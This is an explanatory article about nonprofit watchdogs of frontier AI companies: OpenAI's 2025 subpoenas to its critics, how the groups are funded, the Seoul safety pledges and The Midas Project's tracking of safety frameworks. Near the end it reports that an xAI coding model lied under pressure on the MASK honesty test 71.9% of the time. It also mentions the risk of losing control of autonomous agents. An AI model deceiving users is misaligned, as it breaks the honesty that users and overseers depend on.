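# Watchdog groups that campaign against frontier AI companies, and OpenAI's 2025 subpoenas to its critics

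## OpenAI's charitable origins, AI companies' safety promises, and the groups that watch them

Since 2024 a few small nonprofits have monitored frontier AI companies, the developers of the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These watchdog groups compare a company's promises about safety or governance with what it then does, and they publicise conduct they consider wrong. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has drawn much of their attention, largely because it began as a charity and in late 2024 announced a plan to take its business out of the charity's control. In 2025, while defending a lawsuit brought by its co-founder Elon Musk, OpenAI sent subpoenas (legally binding demands for documents or testimony) to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, including The Midas Project and Encode. The recipients called this an attempt to silence them, while OpenAI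 said it was gathering facts for the lawsuit.

### From research charity to capped-profit company

Musk and Sam Altman launched OpenAI with a group of AI researchers and engineers in December 2015 and were its first co-chairs. OpenAI (2015) described itself as a nonprofit research company, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and said its backers had committed $1 billion. OpenAI (2024) later put its early cash donations at only $137 million, less than a third of it from Musk, plus roughly $100 million in computing credits and discounts.

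By 2019 OpenAI's leaders thought they would need on the order of $10 billion to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the company defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. They did not expect donors to give that much, so in March 2019 they set up a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, which OpenAI (2019) called a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a cap, and anything above it belonged to the nonprofit. The cap for first-round investors was 100 times their investment. In an example from the technology news site TechCrunch, a $10 million investment would reach the cap after returning $1 billion.

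The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. Only a minority of its directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Investors also signed agreements accepting that the mission came first, even if they lost money. Rose Chan Loui, a specialist in nonprofit law, notes that in the agreements, investors were asked to think of their contributions "in the spirit of a donation". The board used its power to dismiss Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but he returned five days later, after the board's membership changed.

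On 27 December 2024 OpenAI published a plan to restructure. It again needed more capital than it had foreseen, and investors at that scale wanted ordinary shares without a cap. The for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation that ran and controlled the business. The nonprofit would receive shares in it and hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. Chan Loui thought the nonprofit would go from controlling parent to typical corporate foundation, very well endowed but no longer in charge of how OpenAI developed AI. Investors had been making money from OpenAI, or hoping to, since 2019, and much of the opposition that followed was about the nonprofit's loss of control. Musk had already sued OpenAI and Altman in August 2024, alleging that they had put profit ahead of the public good, according to The News International's *OpenAI announces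 restructuring plan to create public benefit corporation, raise capital*.

### What a public benefit corporation owes, and to whom

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes such a company as "required to advance its stated mission", but the statute requires less. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* provisions, directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation, with no set weight for each. In Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI must remain accountable to the public and its charitable purpose*, critics of the plan pointed out that a board may lawfully choose profit over purpose, even if a nonprofit appointed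 its members.

Enforcement is weaker still. The company's public benefit purpose gives its directors no duty to the public. They satisfy their duty to the company and its stockholders if a decision is informed, disinterested and not so bad that nobody of sound judgment would approve it. Only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the shares may sue over how directors balance the public benefit against other interests. At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, 2% is worth about $17 billion. For a company listed on a stock exchange, the threshold is 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less, but OpenAI has put off its listing until 2027. The company must report to its stockholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but Delaware does not require it to show the report to anyone else.

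A charity has no shareholders, and the people it exists to help are usually too many and too scattered to sue, so a state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, acts for them. California's *Attorney General's Guide for Charities* explains that tax law encourages gifts to charities, many of which cover costs the government would otherwise bear, and that in return the attorney general oversees whoever holds the money. Section 12598 of the California Government Code gives the attorney general primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts and protecting their assets.

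Two attorneys general had authority over OpenAI's nonprofit: Kathy Jennings of Delaware, its legal home, and Rob Bonta of California, where it operates and holds assets. Delaware law makes the attorney general the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Understanding AI's *There may only be two people who can stop OpenAI's for-profit pivot* explained that a judge might throw out Musk's case because the conversion would not harm him personally, whereas the two officials almost certainly had standing, the legal right to bring a claim. Critics of the restructuring therefore addressed many of their letters and petitions to Bonta and Jennings.

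The attorneys general had to consider whether OpenAI could do this. A charity's purpose binds it, at least for assets already devoted to that purpose. The certificate of incorporation of OpenAI's nonprofit gives it the specific purpose of ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". According to Chan Loui, a charity that wants to change its purpose must go to court, with the attorney general as a necessary party. Under a doctrine called *cy pres*, it must show that the old purpose has become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful, and its assets must then go to purposes reasonably close to the original.

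OpenAI could make two arguments to get around this. The first was that it was changing its activities but not its purpose, since the nonprofit would still spend its wealth on benefiting humanity. Chan Loui finds that plausible for a charity with a general purpose, but not for one whose main activity is to oversee the development of a particular technology. The second argument was that the purpose had become impracticable, because investors would not fund AGI under a nonprofit's control. The counterargument was that the purpose had never been to build AGI first, only to see that it turned out well, and a slower company could do that. The attorneys general eventually negotiated instead of suing, and in October 2025 they allowed a revised plan that left the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, formally in control.

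### Safety promises without penalties

Charity law applied to OpenAI because of its charitable origins. It did not cover the other frontier AI companies, or the safety promises that OpenAI and the others were making to governments and the public. Most of those promises were voluntary until 2026.

The first large set of safety promises dates from 2023, when the White House secured eight commitments from AI companies, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities, protecting them from theft and reporting their limitations. Nobody set up a mechanism to monitor the results. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) later tried to measure compliance in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched 16 companies' public documents for evidence on each, up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with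 OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On securing model weights, the numerical files that make up a trained model, 11 of the 16 scored zero. A zero means only that the researchers found too little public evidence. A company that kept a promise privately could therefore score zero, and outsiders often could not tell it from one that had dropped the promise.

Companies made a second set of safety promises in May 2024, at an international AI summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed the agreement, which is recorded in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework, a policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models, before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. There was already reason to doubt such promises. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety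 commitments* reported that four leading developers had agreed in November 2023 to let governments test their models before release, and that, according to Politico, three of them had not yet provided access by late April 2024.

By November 2025 at least twelve companies had published or announced safety frameworks, according to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), and more than half of the frameworks dated from that year. But each company wrote its own framework, could revise it, and for the most part faced no penalty for departing from it. The main sanction was public embarrassment, perhaps followed by awkward questions from employees, customers or legislators. That required somebody outside the company to read the framework, notice the departure and object publicly.

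*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study from December 2025, found that two jurisdictions had since introduced rules on such documents. In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework. In California, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm DLA Piper, in *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), expected it to be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the United States. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that every developer of the largest models must issue a report before deploying a new one, and that those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework. The provision that matters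 most to watchdog groups, described in an analysis for the California Legislature, is that a large developer faces a civil penalty if it fails to comply with its own framework.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, an amount OpenAI takes in roughly every ten minutes, given its 2026 revenue of about $50 billion. What counts as a violation is also unsettled, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) cautions. The new rules cover only part of the field, and in February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) still described most risk management initiatives as voluntary. Publicity has therefore arguably kept much of its importance, but in California a well-documented complaint can now also start a legal case.

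### The watchdogs and the other critics

Only some of the groups that have criticised OpenAI exist mainly to watch companies. The Midas Project is the clearest case. Tyler Johnston founded it in early 2024, after working at The Humane League, an animal-welfare charity, and the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat. He discussed applying the tactics of animal-rights watchdogs to AI in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Why OpenAI Is Trying to Silence Its Critics (with Tyler Johnston)*. In an early funding application, The Midas Project listed Johnston as its only full-time employee, and most of its campaigners are unpaid volunteers. One of its first campaigns pressed an AI coding startup to test its models for dangerous capabilities. The startup responded by releasing an acceptable use policy, which Johnston did not consider enough. On its website, The Midas Project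 says it has a "pro-technology attitude" and lists among its later work a tracker of the Seoul commitments and a newsletter on the AI industry's politics.

The Tech Oversight Project, led by executive director Sacha Haworth, campaigns against the largest technology companies and took up OpenAI as one of them. It joined The Midas Project in publishing the OpenAI Files, a dossier on the company's leadership and governance. *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025), from The Tech Oversight Project, announced the dossier that June. Ekō, formerly SumOfUs, runs petitions and public campaigns against corporations in many industries, and AI is a small part of its work.

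The remaining groups criticised OpenAI as part of other work. Encode, which began as a youth organisation called Encode Justice, is mainly a lobbying group. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly lists it as one of three sponsors of SB 53, a bill that Anthropic also supported. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology uses legal argument, including submissions to courts and regulators, to reduce risks from new technologies. The Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity had the narrower aim of holding OpenAI to its charitable purpose, and sought California legislation to stop the conversion.

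Two others also give money away. The Future of Life Institute makes grants and lobbies on the dangers of advanced AI, and it does some watchdog work by grading AI companies on safety. It was once friendlier to OpenAI, and it republished the company's announcement on the day of the launch in 2015 (Conn, 2015, *OpenAI Announced*). The San Francisco Foundation is a community foundation, which pools donations and makes grants around the San Francisco Bay. It had no particular history with AI safety, but it was concerned about the fate of a very large charitable asset in its region and helped lead a coalition that petitioned Bonta to protect it.

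OpenAI's subpoenas reached both watchdog groups and organisations that mainly lobby, litigate or make grants.

### Timeline, 2024 to late 2026

- Early 2024: Tyler Johnston founded The Midas Project.
- 21 May 2024: AI companies at the Seoul summit promised to publish safety frameworks.
- August 2024: Musk sued OpenAI and Altman.
- 9 October 2024: Delaware's attorney general opened a review of OpenAI's restructuring.
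- 27 December 2024: OpenAI published its plan for a public benefit corporation outside the nonprofit's control.
- February 2025: The deadline for the Seoul frameworks arrived with the Paris summit.
- 9 April 2025: The San Francisco Foundation's coalition petitioned California's attorney general.
- 17 April 2025: Not For Private Gain (2025), an open letter from legal experts, nonprofits and former OpenAI employees, urged both attorneys general to oppose the plan.
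- 5 May 2025: OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all.
- 15 May 2025: OpenAI (2025) replied to the coalition's petition, telling Bonta that it complied fully with the law.
- 18 June 2025: The Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project released the OpenAI Files.
- In the course of 2025: OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it.
- 29 September 2025: Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53.
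- 27 October 2025: The California Attorney General (2025) and OpenAI concluded a memorandum of understanding on the restructuring.
- 28 October 2025: Delaware's attorney general declared no objection, and OpenAI completed the restructuring.
- 1 January 2026: SB 53 took effect.
- Early 2026: The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53.
- May 2026: A jury found that Musk had sued too late, and he lost his case.
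- May 2026: OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework to meet legal duties in California and the EU.
- 8 June 2026: OpenAI confirmed that it had filed to list its shares on a stock exchange.
- September 2026: Altman confirmed that the listing would wait until 2027.

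## Who pays for the watchdog groups

OpenAI subpoenaed The Midas Project, one of its critics, for information on every source of its funding, including when and how much each donor gave, according to The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came*. Some of that information was already public, though scattered.

American charities file annual tax returns that anyone can read, but they are a poor guide to groups this small. For most charities, the public copy leaves out donors' names. A charity that normally takes in $50,000 a year or less can file a short electronic notice without a budget. Fuller returns often appear a year or more after the money came in. Outsiders therefore learn most of what they know from the groups' own fundraising and from the few funders that publish their grants.

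### The Midas Project's budget

In an appeal to donors in late 2024, The Midas Project said it had spent less than $25,000 since starting that summer. Besides its campaign against the coding startup, it had helped lead a petition accusing OpenAI of slowly abandoning its original mission and had joined a campaign against political deepfakes. It had also built two online platforms, one to monitor changes relevant to AI safety and one for activists, which had about 60 users. Johnston reported about $50,000 in the bank or in pending grants, and expected that to last about a year at the same scale.

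He was asking for another $119,000. His priorities were, in order, a co-founder or programme director, a full-time campaigner, and paid help with the homemade websites, which he feared looked amateurish. $30,000 would be enough for him to hire a second full-time employee.

The $119,000 was the unfunded part of an application to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had granted The Midas Project $31,000, about a fifth of what it asked for. That grant was the group's largest from an institution so far. The money came from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype and has financed work on AI risk for more than a decade. The fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) explains how it divides his money. Twelve evaluators estimate how much good additional funding would do at each applicant, Tallinn sets how far he will defer to each evaluator, and software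 turns the estimates into recommended grants. He can then make some final adjustments. The process recommended $19 million in grants that year, less than 0.2% of it for The Midas Project.

The public record is thinner after 2024. The fund's list for 2025 does not include The Midas Project, but it covers only most of that year's grants. For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million and to announce the recipients in the autumn. A supporter's fundraiser for The Midas Project on the donation site Every.org had raised $490 from five people. The group had enough money for about a year in late 2024 and was still working in 2026, so it must have found more, but its current budget and the names of most of its donors are not readily available.

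### Why adversarial work is hard to fund

Some institutional funders told The Midas Project that its work was difficult to support because it was so adversarial. They worried about their reputations and about legal risk.

A foundation that pays for a campaign against OpenAI may also pay researchers who need OpenAI's cooperation, such as early access to a model for testing. Its trustees may have friends or investments in the industry. A group that accuses named companies and executives of misconduct can also expect legal threats, and its backers may have their correspondence used in a lawsuit. The Midas Project faced this legal risk in 2025, when OpenAI subpoenaed it for information about its donors, and insurers became unwilling to cover the group.

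Individual donors have less to lose, which is why Johnston called small gifts particularly important. But small gifts are a slow way to raise a salary. The five people who gave on Every.org averaged $98 each, and at that rate the group would have needed more than 1,200 donors to raise $119,000. Volunteers fill part of the gap. They can read company documents, watch web pages for changes and collect signatures, and The Midas Project has done much of this kind of work. Volunteers are harder to find for months of legal or financial investigation.

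Tax status was another obstacle, since most mainstream foundations require groups to be tax-exempt and this one had become so only that month. Johnston also conceded that the group had no strong record of changing what AI companies did, and that its campaigns might turn the companies' staff against safety concerns. He thought companies would not take such campaigns seriously until they reached a critical mass, so he needed donors to fund growth before he had results to show them. He said he might rather close the organisation than run it at its current size indefinitely.

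The same fund gave Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology $278,000 in 2024, nine times as much as it gave The Midas Project, although legal work against companies is adversarial too. Evaluators may have had more confidence in an organisation of lawyers than in a new campaign group with one employee.

The largest sums in the field go to less confrontational work. Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, reports receiving a $22.7 million gift for general support from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving in October 2026. That is more than 700 times the size of The Midas Project's 2024 grant.

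### Encode, the legal advocates and the larger organisations

Encode has grown much faster than The Midas Project. In 2024 it received $50,000 of Tallinn's money through another charity, the March On Foundation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) listed $516,000 for Encode, to be paid directly. The fund's recommendations for the groups that watch or challenge AI companies were as follows.

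| Recipient | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The Midas Project | $31,000 | Not listed |
| Encode | $50,000 | $516,000 |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology | $278,000 | $150,000 |
| AI Lab Watch, which tracks AI companies' safety practices | Not listed | $371,000 |

Of the $150,000 for Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, $50,000 was a matching pledge, which Tallinn pays only if other donors also give. Nearly all of Encode's 2025 grant, $504,000, came on the recommendation of a panel of three evaluators: the technology ethicist Nell Watson, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and a third person who chose to remain anonymous. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), the evaluators also suggested another $50,000 for Encode if the whole round grew by $5 million, or $170,000 if it grew by $15 million.

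By August 2026, Encode's website listed ten staff, most of them in Washington, including a general counsel and another lawyer. If each cost $120,000 a year in salary and overheads, which is only a guess, the payroll would be $1.2 million, and Tallinn's 2025 grant would cover about five months. Tallinn is an important funder of Encode, but on that estimate he cannot be the only large one.

Encode's *Donate* page lists six other institutional funders without giving amounts. Three reflect its origins as a youth organisation: the Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund, the We Are Family Foundation and America's Promise Alliance. The others are the Heising-Simons Foundation (a family foundation in California), Prince Harry and Meghan's Archewell Foundation, and the Future of Life Institute.

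The Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded, is far richer than the groups it supports. Politico later reported that in 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave it cryptocurrency worth about $665 million. Musk had given it a much smaller sum, $10 million for research grants, in 2015, before OpenAI existed.

Less is known about who funds the Tech Oversight Project. News reports at its launch in 2022 named two early backers: the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation set up by eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, and the Economic Security Project, an advocacy group concerned with corporate power. Its current donors and the amounts they give are harder to establish.

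Some AI nonprofits disclose more about their funding. Epoch AI's *Our Funding* lists every donation of $70,000 or more with its date, amount and donor. Encode could do the same for its institutional funders without naming individuals who gave small sums. The same threshold would reveal less about The Midas Project, whose largest known grant is well below $70,000. Keeping some names private may also be justified, since a donor may work for one of the companies under scrutiny.

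### Do investors in OpenAI's rivals fund its critics?

Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, complained in The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* that the critics "duck, dodge, bob, and weave on who is really funding them". She said OpenAI wanted to know whether their backers held shares in competing companies, "in this case worth billions of dollars". Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, also described the subpoenas as a search for conflicts of interest or ties to competitors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.

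Tallinn fits O'Leary's description. He led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021, and he was an early investor in DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014. In September 2025 investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion, so a 1% stake was worth about $1.8 billion. OpenAI is therefore right that an investor in one of its main rivals has paid for some of its critics. Encode flatly denies the separate suspicion about Musk, in a statement reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15*.

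The groups' rules on donations do not exclude everyone with a financial stake in AI companies. Encode refuses money from corporations, foreign governments and executives at frontier AI companies. The Midas Project turns down contributions from companies in the industries it monitors and from their leaders, and says it may decline any other gift that could compromise its independence or appear to. Neither rule excludes an investor who holds no executive post. Encode also accepts donations from ordinary employees, and says it has received them from staff at all of the frontier AI companies. Many of those employees own shares in their employer. An OpenAI employee who gives to Encode may be acting against their own financial interest, but an Anthropic employee's gift could serve theirs.

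It is harder to show that Tallinn's investment explains his giving. He helped found the Future of Life Institute in 2014, seven years before Anthropic's funding round. In 2023 he signed its open letter asking all AI developers to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months, which would have held back Anthropic too. In 2025 he committed $1.6 million, most of it in matching pledges, to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to agree to stop developing superintelligent AI. If they did, his Anthropic shares would probably lose much of their value.

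The watchdog groups also criticise OpenAI's rivals. In March 2025 The Midas Project noticed that Anthropic had removed its White House commitments from its website, and two months later it pointed out that Musk's company xAI had missed a deadline for publishing a safety framework. TechCrunch reported both. Encode has campaigned for laws that bind the whole industry, Anthropic included. One in Illinois requires outside audits of frontier AI companies' safety practices, and one in New York requires the companies to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours.

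This evidence does not fully answer the objection. Anthropic supported SB 53, and a company can gain from rules that cost its competitors more than they cost itself. When the Future of Life Institute graded AI companies in July 2025, Anthropic came first with a C+ and OpenAI second with a C. An outside panel set the grades, and a C+ is not high praise, but one of the institute's founders has a stake in Anthropic. A funder can also have an effect without giving instructions, by choosing groups that already hold convenient views and helping them to be heard.

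There is no public evidence that Anthropic's corporate money has reached The Midas Project or Encode, but the suspicion is also understandable because Anthropic has been willing to fund an election fight with its rivals' allies. Molly White, who writes the newsletter Citation Needed, found two super PACs (political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums) on opposite sides of a 2026 congressional primary in New York. One, backed by Anthropic, spent about $3.5 million supporting Alex Bores, a candidate who favoured regulating technology. The other, part of a network linked to OpenAI called Leading the Future, spent $6.3 million against him.

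The objection is strongest against Encode, which received over half a million dollars from Tallinn in the year OpenAI subpoenaed it. Encode could answer much of the objection by publishing what share of its budget he provides. The objection is weak against The Midas Project, because his only known grant to it was $31,000. In both cases, the objection concerns the critics' motives. Readers can judge whether OpenAI broke a promise by checking what it promised and what it did, without knowing who paid for the research.

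### The groups' budgets beside OpenAI's

OpenAI takes in $31,000, the amount of that grant, about every 20 seconds. Much of that revenue pays for computing power, so spending on influence is a fairer comparison. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying for 2024, about seventy times what The Midas Project had spent in total by the time of its appeal that year.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife promised $50 million of their own money to Leading the Future, nearly a hundred times Encode's 2025 grant from Tallinn. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Brockman has since backed away from the full amount after intense criticism. OpenAI also funds nonprofits through its foundation, which in December 2025 announced $40.5 million in grants to 208 of them, more than Tallinn's entire round that year.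 An organisation that hopes for such a grant has a reason not to criticise OpenAI publicly.

Some critics can afford a long dispute, including the Future of Life Institute and the San Francisco Foundation, which manages well over $1 billion. For the smallest groups, a legal demand can be a serious expense even if they have done nothing wrong. A hundred hours of a lawyer's time at $500 an hour, not a high rate for an American litigator, would have used up everything The Midas Project had in the bank or pending in late 2024.

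## Checking companies against their promises

The Midas Project started by reading what companies publish, which a group with one employee and some volunteers can manage. It follows much the same procedure each time. It collects a company's public promises from sources such as safety frameworks, blog posts and agreements with governments, and keeps a dated copy of the exact wording. Software can then check each page for sentences that have been added, changed or removed. When the company releases a model, the group compares the promises with what the company did. Most of the evidence comes from the company itself, especially the system card, a report on the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. If the company's actions don't seem to match its promises, the group asks it to explain and then publishes the findings.

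The Midas Project promises on its website that it will then "publicly press for corrective action" by mobilising employees, customers and allied groups until the company adopts the missing safeguard. Johnston took that part of the method from animal welfare.

### What the cage-free campaigns taught

In *Announcing The Midas Project*, Johnston (2024) presented the group as a way to push AI companies towards stronger self-governance. He argued that the market had failed. Consumers broadly agreed that AI was risky and that the industry should slow down, but they had no obvious way to express this when choosing a product, and the companies were racing each other. Johnston preferred regulation, but he thought it was coming too slowly and that nobody yet knew which safeguards would be most useful. In the meantime, he said, public campaigns could give companies a reason to compete on safety.

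His example was the campaign for cage-free eggs. A group such as The Humane League, his former employer, picks a food company and threatens to tell the company's customers that its eggs come from caged hens. Most customers already dislike the cages, so the campaigners only have to connect that dislike to a brand. The company can end the campaign by promising to switch by a certain date. Such a promise is easy to make when the date is years away, but if the company misses the deadline, campaigners can point to the broken promise instead of having to persuade people that it owes its hens better treatment. Each company that makes the promise also makes those that haven't look worse.

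By 2024 virtually every US food company had promised to go cage-free, according to The Midas Project, but Johnston added that it was an open question how far they would keep their word. The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of campaign groups founded by The Humane League, counts close to nine in ten of the pledges with expired deadlines as fulfilled. But that tally counts companies rather than hens, and many large American pledges fell due only in 2025 or later. About 40% of US laying hens lived outside cages in 2024, while meeting all the pledges would have required roughly 70%. Getting companies to sign was evidently much easier than getting them to change suppliers, and campaigners have spent years following up.

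This kind of leverage is weaker against AI companies than against egg buyers. Anyone can see whether a hen is in a cage, but no comparable test exists for whether an AI model is safe enough to release. Each AI company also runs most of the tests itself and can rewrite its promise afterwards.

Keeping a promise can also cost an AI company far more than a restaurant chain. A chain that changes the eggs it buys pays more for one ingredient, while an AI company that delays a model may lose customers and investors to a rival that does not. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* reported that the company presented this as a collective action problem. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, in The Midas Project's newsletter, quotes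 Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, as saying the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had put Anthropic under enormous pressure to declare that its models lacked dangerous capabilities, though he did not think the company had made unreasonable calls as a result.

A reader of Johnston's 2024 announcement suggested another difference: AI companies probably worry less about their public image than about regulation and losing employees to competitors. The reader also doubted that animal campaigns had ever moved companies that sell mainly to other businesses, as many AI companies do. Johnston replied that catering firms had been among the campaigners' biggest successes, because a single university or hospital could take a multi-million-dollar contract elsewhere. A public database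 of pledges listed 586 from food manufacturers and 60 from distributors. The reader conceded the point about business customers. The point about employees is harder to dismiss, and it bears on whether such campaigns backfire.

### The campaign against Cognition

The Midas Project first tried the method on Cognition, a startup founded in late 2023 and by then valued at $2 billion. Cognition was building Devin, an AI agent that could browse the web and write and run code on its own. As far as The Midas Project could tell, the company had published no safety policy, and it did not answer the group's emails. The group demanded an industry-standard policy based on evaluations, in which a company sets out which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them.

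Supporters could sign a petition, post about Cognition on social media, or use an online "action hub" that gave them small tasks, such as emailing or phoning particular people with influence over the company. Johnston said he planned to continue until the campaign had won.

Some readers questioned the choice of Cognition. One pointed out that it did not seem to train large models of its own but built its product on other developers' models, where much of the risk lay. Johnston basically agreed that the large developers mattered more, but replied that a campaign needs resources in proportion to the size of its target. He said that animal groups had also started with local restaurants that served foie gras before taking on McDonald's. He argued that Cognition was making a risky product, was well behind on safety and was "small enough that they can't afford to ignore this".

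Cognition responded by releasing an acceptable use policy. Such a policy sets rules for customers and need not commit the company to testing its own product, so it was not the kind of document the campaigners wanted. It is also unclear how much credit the campaign deserves, since most software companies eventually publish one. Johnston himself considered the campaign's record weak.

Cognition had also made no promise that the campaigners could hold it to, so they had to get one first, and they had little to threaten it with. At the Seoul summit, three weeks before the campaign began, sixteen larger companies had made a promise with a deadline.

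### Grading the Seoul pledge

The Midas Project's Seoul Tracker graded the sixteen companies on whether they had published a safety framework by 10 February 2025, when the Paris summit opened, and on how good it was. It divided the pledge into five components, which probably correspond to the pledge's five undertakings on managing risk. The companies agreed to assess the risks of their models, to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, to explain how they would keep risks below them, to decide in advance what they would do if a model crossed one, and to keep improving their ability to do all this. In the extreme case, they promised not to develop or deploy a model that crossed a threshold.

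The Midas Project (2025) announced that ten of the sixteen companies had not publicly fulfilled every component of the pledge, among them Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral AI. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations' telecommunications agency, cited the tracker and reported that six companies had fully met the pledge, four had partly met it and six had fallen short. A company could therefore satisfy every component and still get a B- or lower. The Midas Project considered all the companies' risk thresholds vague and incomplete, including those of OpenAI and Microsoft, but credited several companies with addressing serious dangers such as biological weapons.

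*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the public versions of every framework of this kind. The dates for the sixteen original signatories are listed below.

| Company | First public framework |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19 September 2023 |
| OpenAI | 18 December 2023 |
| Google | 17 May 2024 |
| Naver | 17 June 2024 |
| Meta | 3 February 2025 |
| G42 | 6 February 2025 |
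| Microsoft | 8 February 2025 |
| Amazon | 9 February 2025 |
| xAI | 10 February 2025 (draft) |
| Cohere | 11 February 2025 |
| IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | None by September 2026 |

The six companies without a framework are probably the six that got an F. The other ten grades involve much more judgement. The tracker's creator advised readers not to take them too seriously, calling them one opinionated view of what the companies had written and, where there was evidence, what they had done.

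The dates are also some evidence that deadlines work. Six companies published their first framework between 3 and 11 February 2025. The tracker had little to do with this, because it came out as the deadline arrived and the companies had made their promise to governments. It could still influence companies that were late. xAI's draft consisted largely of placeholders. The company published a fuller version in August 2025, three months after The Midas Project drew attention to its delay, but it is unknown whether it would have done so anyway. The grades have evidently not been enough to make the six companies without a framework publish one.

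These grades go out of date. Seven of the ten companies in the table that published a framework have revised it since the tracker appeared. In April 2026, for example, Meta changed its response to a model with a "high" level of risk from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that outside reviewers working for the Future of Life Institute judged that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause if their systems reached specified danger thresholds.

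### One Watchtower entry from promise to verdict

The Midas Project tracks such changes in Watchtower, a public log of edits to AI companies' safety policies and apparent breaches of them. One of the clearest entries is about xAI.

In the safety framework it published on 20 August 2025, xAI promised to deploy a system only if the system maintained "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK", as quoted in AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. MASK is a test that first establishes what a model believes and then pressures it to contradict that belief. A week later xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, which had a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. xAI said the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding.

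Gallagher filed the case under "Ignoring the rules". She argued that the risk of losing control of a model was, if anything, greater when it acted on its own, as coding agents do. Her verdict seems right, at least on the wording, because the sentence covers "system deployment" and makes no exception for coding models. If xAI had wanted an exception, it could have included one a week earlier. The next relevant model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just within the limit. Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but it has to be a dishonesty rate for the comparison to work. A criticized company could use a small error like this to discredit a whole entry.

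xAI never made a correction. The number was still in the version of 30 December 2025, but in June 2026 xAI replaced it with a general statement about judging whether risks are acceptable. Zhu found no explanation from the company. An entry like this can show that a company broke a promise, but not that the promise was a good one. Even full compliance would not have shown that xAI's models were safe. AI Lab Watch thought MASK had almost nothing to do with the danger of a model catastrophically acting against its developers' intentions.

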